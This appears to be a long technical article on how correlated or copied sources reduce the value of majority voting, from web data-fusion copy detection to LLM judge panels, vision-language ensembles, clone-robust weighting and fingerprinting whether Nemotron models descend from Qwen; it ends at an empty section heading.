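The follow-up also improved the detection of partial copying. The 2009 model treats each fact separately, so a site that copies a few records and fills in the others itself can look independent, because every disagreement counts against copying. But copiers tend to take whole records. In one worked example, two sites agree on 12 details and disagree on 8. Under the revised model, copying is only 1.4 times as likely as independence when the agreements are scattered across five records, but 188 times as likely when they make up three complete records. The simpler model gives a ratio of 0.07 in both cases.

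Chains of copying can also cause a vote to be discounted twice. If D copies C and E copies D, comparing sites two at a time may suggest that E copied both. If E copies 80% of its values and finds 20% itself, it should keep 0.2 of a vote, but it keeps only 0.04 when both dependences are treated as certain. Two sites that copied the same unseen third site can also look like copies of each other, but the discount is still appropriate because their values have a single origin.

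To separate direct copying from indirect copying, the 2010 method first picks the relationships that would account for most of the overlap, then checks whether any other pair shares more than these would produce. In a test on 18 weather sites, 79% of the links it reported were in the answer key, and it found 79% of the key's 14 links. The corresponding figures for the 2009 model were 50% and 43%. Only 5 of the 14 links were between sites that acknowledged a partnership. The researchers had inferred the other nine, mostly by looking for overlapping data, and they didn't score the direction of copying.

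Deliberate copiers can also avoid detection. Dong and colleagues simulated an attack on a collection of 25 sites by one bad site and its copies. Even 1,000 exact copies could not overturn any true value. But when the copies filled in half of their other values at random, they looked independent, and a group of six attackers was enough to overturn a true value. Four were enough if the original bad site was accurate about everything except its target.

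### The cost of comparing every pair

The 877 bookstores form about 384,000 pairs, and the algorithm compares them again in every round. A larger set of 3,182 stores forms about 5 million pairs, and exhaustive copy detection on it took more than three hours. The methods in *Scaling up Copy Detection* reduced this to about eight seconds. They use an index that lists the sites giving each value, starting with the values that would be the strongest evidence of copying if shared. They skip pairs that share no value, stop comparing a pair once the evidence is clear, and update only what has changed in later rounds. In a detailed comparison on a smaller bookstore set, the fast method made nearly the same decisions about copying as the slow one.

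### Correlation without copying

Sources can be related in ways that the 2009 model doesn't cover. Berti-Equille and colleagues give the example of a film reviewer who always contradicts another reviewer and so cancels that person's vote. In *Fusing Data with Correlations*, Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues (2015) examine programs that extract statements from web pages. Two programs may make the same mistake because they use similar rules, even if neither copied the other. Others may rarely overlap because one reads tables and the other reads ordinary text, so the fact that only one of them finds a statement is little reason to doubt it.

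Their method measures how often sources coincide on true statements and, separately, how often they coincide on false ones. The difference matters a great deal. Suppose three programs each pick up 60% of the true statements and 20% of the false ones, and all three report a certain statement. Their formulas give these effects on the odds that it is true:

| How the three programs are related | Odds multiplied by |
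|---|---|
| Independent | 27 |
| Exact copies | 3 |
| Find the same true statements, but make separate mistakes | 75 |
| Make the same mistakes, but find true statements separately | 1.1 |

Agreement in the third case should count for more than agreement between independent programs, so discounting it would be a mistake. In the fourth case, agreement is almost worthless, and even treating the programs as copies would give it too much weight.

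On a version of the bookstore data scored by individual authors, 97% of the authors that the 2009 method accepted were correct, but it found only 82% of the correct authors that the stores had listed. Pochampally and colleagues say it missed the rest partly because it discounts votes for true values as well as false ones. Across three datasets, their own method scored about 5% higher on a measure combining these two rates than the same method without correlations. However, their method needs examples with known answers, and the gain could be smaller on new data because they estimated the correlations from the same answers they used for scoring.

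### Differences between websites and language models

A bookstore that copies a listing takes a specific value from a specific source, but language models rarely get their answers this way. Distillation can change a model's answers to questions that never appeared in the teacher's outputs, and a web page can influence an answer without supplying it. A copy rate of 0.8 therefore has no clear equivalent for language models, and unless an answer comes with citations, there may be no identifiable source.

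Unrelated language models can also make the same errors without copying, such as on misleading questions, and the 2009 model could wrongly classify them as copiers. It would then discount their agreement on every question, including ordinary ones where they may be nearly independent, and might still discount it too little on the misleading ones.

Tests of language models often use multiple choice, which leaves few ways to be wrong. With four options and the same assumptions as in the bookshop example above, a shared wrong answer multiplies the odds of copying by about 12 instead of 400, and by less if one wrong option is especially tempting. Researchers therefore need more shared mistakes to conclude that two language models are related.

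## A nine-model judging panel worth about two votes

Developers often use language models to grade other models' output because human graders are slow and expensive. To avoid relying on one grader's quirks, some take a majority vote among models from several companies. Kohli, a researcher at Apple, tested how much information such a panel contains by giving nine models questions with known answers and counting the mistakes they shared. Because the answers were known, Kohli didn't have to estimate them together with the relationships between voters, as the web methods do.

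The panel had two models from OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), two from Meta (Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout), and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Kohli counts each developer as a model family, so the panel had seven families.

The questions came from three datasets about what follows from a short text. Two of them, MNLI and SNLI, ask whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The third, AlphaNLI, gives the beginning and end of a story and asks which of two events better explains what happened in between. Kohli took 1,000 questions from each dataset and counted as correct the answer that the most people had chosen out of 100. Those human answers come from ChaosNLI, a collection that Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) describe in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*

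### From correlations to votes

On MNLI, the judges were wrong on between 28% and 36% of the questions. Nine judges form 36 pairs, and the error correlation of these pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.391. The formula for the effective number of votes then gives:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

The 95% confidence interval for the panel's effective number of votes runs from 2.07 to 2.31. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Five judges provide 1.96 votes on average, and the other four together add only 0.22.

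Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the answer options or making the models' sampling more random hardly changed how many votes the panel was worth. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering lowered that number to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

A second estimate divides 9 by the largest eigenvalue of the nine-by-nine table of correlations. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the judges' total variation follows one particular pattern of errors, and the nine eigenvalues always add up to 9. The largest would be 1 if the judges erred independently, giving nine votes, and 9 if they were identical, giving one vote. Kohli found a largest eigenvalue of 4.17, which gives 2.16 votes.

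The two estimates coincide exactly when every judge has the same average correlation with the rest of the panel. Their closeness here suggests that no judge's average is far from the others', but it doesn't mean that all pairs are equally correlated. The eigenvalue estimate doesn't reveal hidden copies either. For the earlier example of four identical models and one unrelated model, it gives 5/4, or 1.25 votes, instead of 2.

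Model family explained little of the correlation between judges. The OpenAI pair and the Meta pair each had a correlation of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for judges from different families. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.93 votes. But the panel had only two same-family pairs, so it is a weak test of whether family matters.

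### A simulated panel of independent judges

To find out what the correlation costs in accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel whose members make the same kinds of mistakes as the real judges, but independently:

1. Sort the questions into three equal groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, as a measure of difficulty.
2. For each judge and each group, count how often the judge gives each answer when a particular answer is correct.
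3. For each question, draw a vote for every judge from these frequencies, without regard to the other judges' votes.
4. Take the majority, repeat 10,000 times, and record how often it is correct.

On MNLI, the simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, while the real panel was right 72.0% of the time. The table also includes a fourth test on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance.

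| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote of the nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Correlation also makes unanimous verdicts less reliable than they look. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI questions, and they were wrong on 9.1% of these. Kohli calculates that independent judges of similar accuracy would be wrong on only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts.

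For comparison, Kohli estimated the effective number for human annotators as 5.8 on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. These figures come from drawing ten answers per question from the pool of human answers, rather than from observing ten particular people. The comparison favours people because the same annotators also determined the correct answers. It also favours them because individual carelessness scatters their errors, which lowers the correlation without making anyone more accurate.

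### The best judge and the average judge

The best single judge roughly matched the panel on MNLI and clearly beat it on the other three tests. But someone has to label questions to find out which judge is best, and the answer can change with the task. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on MNLI, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate on SNLI and RewardBench. Using the same scores to pick the best of nine judges and to report its accuracy also slightly overstates that accuracy.

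A user without labelled questions can't measure which judge is best, so the relevant comparison is between the panel and a judge picked at random. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, and their combined vote scored 4.5 points higher. A panel can be worth using even when it contains only two effective votes, though five judges might do nearly as well as nine. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the MNLI panel more accurate. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o.

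### Why reweighting the judges hardly helped

Kohli tried to close the gap with two standard alternatives to a plain majority. The first weights each judge by its accuracy, measured on four-fifths of the questions and applied to the rest. The second, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, needs no answer key. Like the procedure for websites, it alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating each judge's pattern of mistakes, but it doesn't check for copying.

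Neither Dawid-Skene estimation nor accuracy weighting closed more than 11% of the gap on any of the four tests. The best result came from Dawid-Skene estimation on AlphaNLI, where it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%. On MNLI, it lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%, while accuracy weighting raised it only to 72.2%.

Weighting votes by accuracy could change few results on MNLI because the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%. With weights that similar, four judges could never outvote the other five, so the weights could matter only when the votes split three ways and no answer had five.

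A more basic problem is that both methods assume judges err independently once the right answer is fixed so, like log-odds weights, they don't discount a redundant judge's vote. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme could recover much from such correlated votes, but these two tests show only that methods that ignore correlation don't correct for it. A third method that did use the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, though it lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points.

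### Ambiguous questions

Some of what the study counts as shared error is disagreement about the right answer. Nie and colleagues chose SNLI and MNLI questions on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. In one, a person is gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the question is whether this implies that "the person is falling to safety with the parachute". Fifty people said it did, and fifty said it neither implied nor contradicted the statement. If all nine models choose the answer that the key rejects, the study counts nine simultaneous errors.

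All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI questions. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Of these 51 questions, 36 were in the third of the dataset with the most human disagreement, and on 22, fewer than half the annotators supported the official answer.

But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth 2.67 votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.30 instead of 0.39. The RewardBench result of 1.99 votes also supports this, because RewardBench's answers don't depend on a close human vote.

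Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on the same three datasets. Scored against a single correct answer, the panel was worth 1.97 votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. Instead of assuming one correct answer, they then compared the panel's split of votes with the split among 100 people. The panel matched the human split about as well as 2.3 randomly chosen people would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Allowing for ambiguity raises the panel's value somewhat, but leaves it far below 32 votes.

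### Difficulty that people don't notice

The simulation accounts for question difficulty only to the extent that human disagreement measures it. Kohli attributes 6.8% of the MNLI gap to difficulty when the questions are split into three groups and 13.5% when they are split into ten, so three groups evidently miss some of the effect. Even with ten groups, 66% to 87% of the gap remained unexplained, depending on the dataset.

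In another check, Kohli shuffled each judge's mistakes among questions with similar levels of human disagreement. This kept any correlation due to differences in human disagreement and removed the rest. The mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

However, a question can be easy for people and misleading for language models. In the earlier example of easy and misleading questions, two models with no common ancestor had an error correlation of 0.53, higher than any correlation in the table above. If people found the misleading questions as easy as the others, neither of Kohli's checks would detect the cause.

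The cause of the judges' shared errors matters little when deciding how far to trust a unanimous verdict, because the verdict is wrong equally often either way. It matters more for independence weighting. Discounting two near-copies gives the other judges more weight, but if all nine get the same misleading questions wrong, no judge is more redundant than the rest, and shifting weight among them won't help much.

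### Panels that beat their best member

Even when the effective number of votes is low, the best judge may not beat the majority. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check labels on Amazon product listings. The 21 judges had a mean error correlation of 0.36, or about 2.6 effective votes, but none was more accurate than the majority. However, the scoring favoured the majority, because the researchers accepted the original label without human review for the 89% of listings where the vote agreed with it. An expert checked 400 of these listings and found that 12 were labelled incorrectly.

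A panel can also improve while its effective number barely changes. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models judge whether computer programs were correct, then replaced one randomly chosen vote with the result of running some tests. The effective number went from 2.61 to 2.57, but accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%. The entire gain came from the 16% of programs on which the models had split four to three, since changing one vote can't reverse a wider majority. The best single judge was still more accurate, at 87.2%.

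### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, any two would have matched a third of the time.

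The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was 74.6%. Fifteen independent models with the same accuracies would reach a correct majority about 98% of the time, so correlation lowered the vote's accuracy here too. But unrelated models can also choose the same tempting wrong option, and some of the hardest questions were faulty. Several were about a document that the models had not received. Only five questions were answered incorrectly by all 15 models, however, so faulty questions of this kind can't account for most of the shortfall.

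Manrique and colleagues also point out that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and conclude that the models collectively know the answers. That is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

### Three models on 568 forecasts

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model estimated the probability of a yes outcome for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, about events such as elections or product launches whose outcomes were already known. A model's error on a question is its probability minus the outcome, where yes is 1 and no is 0. The error correlations for the three pairs of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82.

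With a mean correlation of 0.77, the formula gives three models 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or 1.18 votes. Spiro reports about 1.3, which is the maximum for any number of such models, not the value for three. Some models may have learned the outcomes in training, but removing the 27% of questions on which all three were extremely confident and right barely changed the mean correlation, which became 0.78.

These correlations are not directly comparable with Kohli's, because every forecaster's error on a question includes the same unpredictable outcome. Suppose yes and no are equally common, and two people who know nothing about the events each answer 50%, give or take a random amount, typically 20 percentage points, chosen independently. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, higher than that of any pair of models in the study. The high correlations do show that averaging the three forecasts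 removes little of their error, but they can arise without any similarity in how the forecasters were made or how they reason.

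## Image question answering: one vote per model family

Bugaud combined 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Five are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, so the ensemble is a better test of the effect of family than Kohli's panel, which had only two same-family pairs. Bugaud sorted the models into eight families by architecture and tried several ways to stop the largest family from dominating the vote.

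The questions came from three benchmarks. VQAv2 has general questions about photographs, such as how many birds are on a fence. TextVQA requires reading text in the image, for instance on a shop sign. GQA covers objects and how they relate, and its questions often take several steps of reasoning.

### How much the models overlap

| | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation within families | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
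| Mean error correlation across families | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Effective number of votes, as published | 2.86 | 3.59 | 2.49 |
| Effective number from the largest eigenvalue | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Related models shared more mistakes than unrelated ones on all three benchmarks. The gap is about three times the one Kohli measured in a panel where each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. But the unrelated models in Bugaud's ensemble also had strongly correlated errors.

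The published effective numbers are not comparable with Kohli's. They appear to come from a formula that also counts the smaller patterns of error. The last row of the table instead uses Kohli's second method, which divides the number of models by the largest eigenvalue. The simple correlation formula is consistent with the lower figures in that row. Even if every pair on VQAv2 had only the cross-family correlation of 0.53, 17 models would be worth 17/(1 + 16 × 0.53), or 1.8 votes.

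By the same formula, eight models from eight different families would be worth 1.7 votes, so the other nine add very little. Bugaud tested this by keeping only the best model from each family. Accuracy fell from 86.70% to 86.63% on VQAv2 and stayed at 64.02% on GQA. The drop was larger on TextVQA, from 85.87% to 85.13%.

### Voting in two rounds

Bugaud's baseline, calibrated voting, weights each model by its accuracy on the type of question at hand and ignores families. Hierarchical family voting adds a preliminary round:

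1. Sort the models into families.
2. Within each family, add up the members' votes, weighted by accuracy, and keep only the leading answer.
3. Give that answer one vote, weighted by the family's accuracy.
4. Add up the family votes and choose the answer with the highest total.

Suppose five models from one family count three birds on a fence, while four models from four other families count four. If all the models are equally accurate, an ordinary vote gives three birds by five votes to four. Family voting gives each family one vote, so the result is four birds by four votes to one.

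### Why family voting gained nothing overall

On 2.5% of the VQAv2 questions, the best single model was right but calibrated voting was wrong. Bugaud calls these questions misleading and attributes the errors to related models outvoting the best one. Family voting got 26% of these questions right. It did worse than calibrated voting on a much larger group of easy questions, where the best model and the calibrated vote were both right but some families disagreed.

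| VQAv2 questions | Share of all questions | Change in accuracy | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.5% | +26.0 points | +0.65 points |
| Easy, with some families dissenting | 47.7% | −1.5 points | −0.72 points |

Together, these two groups lower overall accuracy by 0.07 points. Across all questions, accuracy falls by 0.13 points, from 86.70% to 86.57%. Family voting changes the answer to 1,229 questions, correcting 375 errors and introducing 404 new ones.

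The 26-point gain is also less impressive than it sounds. Bugaud selected the misleading questions because calibrated voting gets them wrong, so it scores zero on them by definition and no other rule can do worse. Following the best model would score 100%. Bugaud also selected the questions without checking whether the models that outvoted the best one were related.

The losses on VQAv2 came from open-ended questions, where accuracy fell by 0.65 points. Accuracy rose by 0.19 points on counting questions and 0.06 on yes-or-no questions. On GQA, family voting raised accuracy by 0.16 points overall, and the largest improvement was 2.04 points on questions that compare objects. On TextVQA, it lowered accuracy by 0.60 points.

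### Weak families and concentrated skill

The TextVQA results show that family voting can fail by giving weak families too much influence. In Bugaud's tests, the InternVL3 family scored only 49.3% and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 46.4%, while the best single model scored 82.9%. Under calibrated voting, five models that read text well can easily outvote two that read it poorly. With one vote per family, the two weak models can win if they agree and the families' accuracy weights are too similar to prevent it.

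The InternVL3 figure may partly reflect how Bugaud ran the model or scored its answers. *InternVL3* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 80.2% on TextVQA for the 8-billion-parameter version and 74.1% for the smallest version, which has under a billion parameters. A weighting rule still has to handle such a model, because a badly configured model harms the vote as much as a bad one.

The second failure occurs when one family has most of the relevant skill. The Qwen models were especially good at reading text, and they didn't all misread the same signs. Reducing them to a single answer discards votes that could have corrected the combined result. This probably also explains why keeping one model per family reduced accuracy on TextVQA but had little effect elsewhere.

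Bugaud tried to fix the first problem by raising each family's weight to a power, which widens the gap between strong and weak families. This raised accuracy over calibrated voting by 0.49 points on VQAv2 and by 0.25 on GQA, although the GQA gain was not statistically significant. It didn't help on TextVQA, where the loss remained 0.60 points.

### Dividing by family size to a power

A softer rule keeps every model's vote but divides it by the size of its family raised to a power, ρ:

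Adjusted weight = calibrated weight / (family size)^ρ

With ρ = 0 there is no discount, and with ρ = 1 each family's members share a single vote. Bugaud used ρ = 0.4, which gives each of five equally accurate related models 1/5^0.4, or 0.53 of a vote. Together they have 2.6 votes instead of 5. The paper gives the divisor as about 2.1, but 5^0.4 is 1.9. In the bird example, the four unrelated models would still win by 4 votes to 2.6. With only two unrelated models, the family of five would win under the softer rule but lose under family voting.

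The measured correlations may explain why an intermediate discount works better. If all the models are equally accurate, each has an error variance of 1, and the average correlations on VQAv2 hold for every pair, then each model's error has three parts. All the models share a part with variance 0.53, which no choice of weights can remove. Models in the same family share a further part with variance 0.14, and the remaining 0.33 is specific to each model.

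Averaging five relatives shrinks only the last part, from 0.33 to 0.066. Without the part that all the models share, the family's average has a variance of 0.14 + 0.066 = 0.206, compared with 0.47 for a model with no relatives. The best weights for averaging numerical estimates are inversely proportional to these variances, so the family should have 0.47/0.206, or 2.3 times the weight of a lone model. The same calculation gives 2.5 on TextVQA and 2.1 on GQA. These figures apply to averages rather than majority votes, but they are much closer to 2.6 than to 1 or 5.

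Bugaud's refined rule also multiplies each model's weight by a measure of its family's quality. A large family that performs well therefore regains some of the influence the size discount removes, and a small, weak family gains little from being small.

### The learned scorer

The most elaborate method trains a classifier to choose among candidate answers. For each question, it calculates features of the five answers with the most support, such as how many models and families chose each answer, how accurate those models are, and how far the answer leads the next one. The classifier learns from questions with known answers which features indicate a correct one. It can then choose an answer that only a minority of models support, if those models have a good record. Bugaud trained it on four-fifths of each dataset and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every question had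 been in a test set.

| Method | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.29% | 82.88% | 64.25% |
| Calibrated voting | 86.70% | 85.87% | 64.02% |
| Family voting | 86.57% | 85.27% | 64.18% |
| Family voting, with weak families reduced | 87.19% | 85.27% | 64.27% |
| Size discount | 86.80% | 85.97% | 64.30% |
| Size discount and family quality | 86.87% | 86.07% | 64.33% |
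| Learned scorer | 87.38% | 86.48% | 66.47% |

The size discount with family quality beat calibrated voting by a small but statistically significant 0.17 to 0.31 percentage points. On VQAv2, 0.17 points is about 34 more correct answers out of 20,000. The rule needs an answer key to measure accuracy, although Bugaud describes it as training-free. The family-voting weights came from the same questions used to score the result.

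Choosing fewer models can help as much as weighting them. Calibrated voting among four models from four families scored 87.19% on VQAv2, higher than the refined rule scored with all 17. Bugaud blames redundancy for the decline as more models were added, but the comparison doesn't show whether the added models lowered the score because they were related or because they were less accurate.

The learned scorer gained 0.68 points on VQAv2, 0.61 on TextVQA and 2.45 on GQA. Nearly all of the VQAv2 gain came from counting questions, which improved by 2.01 points. Little of that gain can be credited to family information. In a simplified version of the scorer, an answer's lead over the next answer alone provided 0.43 of the 0.55-point gain. Removing all the consensus features, including the number of families behind an answer, reduced the gain by only 0.02 points, though the other features may have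 carried some of the same information.

### Who defines a family

All of these rules except calibrated voting depend on someone's list of families, and a model can belong to more than one family depending on what the list tracks. Bugaud counts Molmo2, InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision as separate families from Qwen2.5-VL. However, their developers started from Alibaba's language models too:

- Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molmo2*, describe an 8-billion-parameter version based on Qwen3.
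- InternVL3's 8-billion-parameter version began with the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, according to Zhu and colleagues.
- Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-OneVision*, chose Qwen-2 as their language model.

Half of the eight families therefore include a descendant of some Qwen model. This may have contributed to the high correlation across families, although Bugaud did not test that. Grouping the models by their language model instead would put some models with the same designer and much the same training data in different families. For example, the Molmo2 series also has a version based on OLMo, an unrelated language model, and InternVL3 has one based on InternLM3.

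The accuracy of family voting depends on how the models are grouped. Bugaud tested several groupings of a subset of 11 models on VQAv2. Family voting scored 86.86% with the original five families in that subset, but only 86.36% after merging them into three. Splitting the Qwen2.5 models by whether and how they had extra training for the task raised the score to 86.96%. The highest and lowest scores differ by 0.6 points, more than three times the refined rule's gain over calibrated voting on this benchmark.

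Bugaud also used an algorithm to group all 17 models by their error correlations. With five groups, family voting scored 86.84%, compared with 86.57% for the architectural families. The two groupings overlapped only modestly (0.29, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match), so architecture is evidently a rough guide to which models share mistakes.

### Renamed copies

People can also exploit labels to gain votes. Under family voting, the five Qwen models share one vote, but if someone released a copy of one under a new name, the copy would get its own vote. Under the power rule, if one of five related models passed as a new family, the group's total would rise from 2.6 votes to 3.3.

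Even with correct family labels, the power rule gives a family more votes for adding copies. A family of 100 exact copies would get 100^0.6, or about 16, votes, while family voting would give it one. The power rule therefore makes better use of ordinary related models but gives less protection against deliberate copying.

Some models are copies of others under new names. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that two members of the Stanford team behind Llama3-V, a vision-language model, admitted plagiarizing MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest had developed. They said they would withdraw their model. Before social media users exposed the copying, a list that grouped models by developer would have given the two models separate votes. A model fingerprint can sometimes reveal which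 model another was copied from.

### Clone-robust weighting

Clone-robust weighting, like the climate rule, uses the distances between voters instead of labels. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, set out what such weights should satisfy. Their main application is combining test scores when some of the tests are nearly identical, but the same requirements make sense for models in an ensemble:

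- Every voter keeps some weight.
- Voters in symmetrical positions get equal weight.
- Near-copies get nearly equal weight.
- Small changes in the voters cause only small changes in the weights.
- Adding a near-copy of one voter barely changes the weights of distant voters.

The last requirement makes the weights clone-robust. It lets the original and its close neighbours lose weight when the copy is added, so the copy's influence comes mainly from the voters it resembles.

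Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that treating near-copies equally conflicts with a stricter requirement, that a group of near-copies should always have almost the same total weight as the single voter they replace. Suppose one voter stands far from three near-copies, so that the three share half the weight. If they are equally far from one another, symmetry gives each one 1/6. But if two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, applying the stricter requirement twice gives the third 1/4 and the other two 1/8 each. This holds however close together all three are, so tiny differences among near-copies could double a voter's weight.

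Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) apply a similar idea in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* to the answers that people compare when a language model is trained on human preferences. The duplicates in this case are the answers rather than the voters. They prove that adding near-copies of an answer can substantially change the scores the standard training method produces, and propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others.

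Their weights depend on how much of the space of possible answers is closer to each submitted answer than to any other submitted answer. Berriaud and Wattenhofer object that this can treat near-copies very unequally. On a line from 0 to 1, for example, answers at 0.20, 0.21 and 0.80 would get 20.5%, 30% and 49.5% of the weight. The distant answer keeps almost half, as it should, but one near-copy gets about 1.5 times as much as the other.

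Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, offer a method that works with any measure of distance and avoids this fault. It has three steps:

1. Choose a distance threshold and link every pair of voters that are no farther apart than that.
2. Put voters with exactly the same links in one class, counting each voter as linked to itself. Give every class equal weight and divide it equally among the members.
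3. Repeat for every threshold from zero up to a chosen maximum, and average the weights.

Suppose two near-copies are 0.1 apart, a third voter is more than 1 away from both, and the maximum threshold is 1. At thresholds below 0.1, all three are in separate classes, and the third voter gets 1/3 of the weight. From 0.1 upwards, the near-copies form one class and the third voter gets 1/2. Its average weight is 0.1 × 1/3 + 0.9 × 1/2, or about 48%, compared with 33% in an ordinary vote. Against a hundred near-copies, all within 0.1 of one another, it would still get at least 45%.

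Berriaud and colleagues also prove a limit on the total weight someone can gain by adding any number of near-copies. But this limit is weak for ensembles of ordinary size. With 17 models and equally weighted thresholds, the formula gives a limit below 100% only if each copy's distance from the original is less than about 0.2% of the maximum threshold. Actual gains can be much smaller than the limit, as the three-voter example shows.

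The user chooses which distance the method uses. A distance based on raw answers will make accurate models look like copies of one another, as in the climate ensembles. A distance based on shared errors avoids this, but it places ordinary related models only slightly closer together than unrelated ones. A standard formula converts a correlation r into the distance √(2(1 − r)). Applied to Bugaud's average correlations on VQAv2, it puts related models 0.81 apart and unrelated models 0.97 apart. If the thresholds ran evenly from 0 to 0.97, related models would count as fully separate voters at 84% of them. An exact copy under a new name would be at distance zero and would share its original's weight at every threshold, but the five Qwen models would keep most of their extra votes.

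## Nemotron and Qwen: testing whether one model descends from another

NVIDIA documents that many of its Nemotron models started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models, while others started from Meta's Llama weights or from weights that NVIDIA trained itself. A voting rule that groups models by developer would put Nemotron and Qwen in different families. It would therefore give separate votes to some closely related models, much as it would to a renamed copy.

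NVIDIA has published this ancestry, so Nemotron is a good test of tools that try to detect descent by examining the models themselves. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested two such tools, one from the technology company Cisco and one from VAIL, a company that fingerprints AI models. The researchers work for these two companies, which both have a commercial interest in fingerprinting, although Cisco's tool is open source.

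### One fingerprint from weights, one from behaviour

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit calculates five measures of similarity between two models' weights and averages them into a single score. VAIL's method compares behaviour instead. It runs every model on the same input and records the logits, which are the scores the model gives to possible next tokens (words or parts of words). It uses the logits to build a simplified linear version of each model, then summarizes that version as a list of the sizes of its eigenvalues. The method treats models with similar lists as similar.

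For each Nemotron model, the researchers ranked all the other models in a catalogue by similarity and counted how many of the nearest ones were Qwen models. They did not set a threshold for calling two models related. They took the nearest 15 of the 184 models in Cisco's catalogue and the nearest 100 of the 1,159 in VAIL's. If similarity had nothing to do with ancestry, Qwen's share of these neighbours should be close to its share of the catalogue.

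| | Qwen share by weights (Cisco) | Qwen share by behaviour (VAIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |
| Neighbours of Qwen-based Nemotron models | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Neighbours of Nemotron models with NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Neighbours of Llama-based Nemotron models | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Neighbours of Google models | 9.7% | 14.9% |
| Neighbours of Meta models | 3.6% | 2.2% |

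The Qwen-based models had 1.7 times as many Qwen neighbours as Qwen's share of the catalogue predicts when models were compared by weights, and 1.9 times as many when they were compared by behaviour. Neither method found more Qwen models than expected near the controls, which were Google and Meta models with no documented Qwen ancestry. The three Nemotron groups also ranked in the expected order. When the researchers shuffled the group labels 100,000 times, they got an equally clear ordering at most once.

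These group averages would not settle the ancestry of any single model. When models were compared by weights, each Qwen-based Nemotron model had between one and five Qwen models among its 15 nearest neighbours, but the range was the same for models with NVIDIA's own weights. When they were compared by behaviour, at least one Qwen-based model had no Qwen models among its nearest 100. This may be partly because other Qwen-based Nemotron models, which are also close relatives, were probably counted as NVIDIA models.

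The two methods disagreed about the models with NVIDIA's own weights, which looked more Qwen-like than average in behaviour but not in weights. NVIDIA has trained on text generated by Qwen models, which could change a model's behaviour without passing on any weights. Chang and colleagues mention that explanation but can't rule out that the disagreement comes from differences between the catalogues or the methods. They also warn that shared data, tokenizers or architectures can make models similar, and that several of the Nemotron models are versions of one another, so they may provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Cisco describes a fingerprint match as a reason to investigate further rather than proof.

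### What counts as descent

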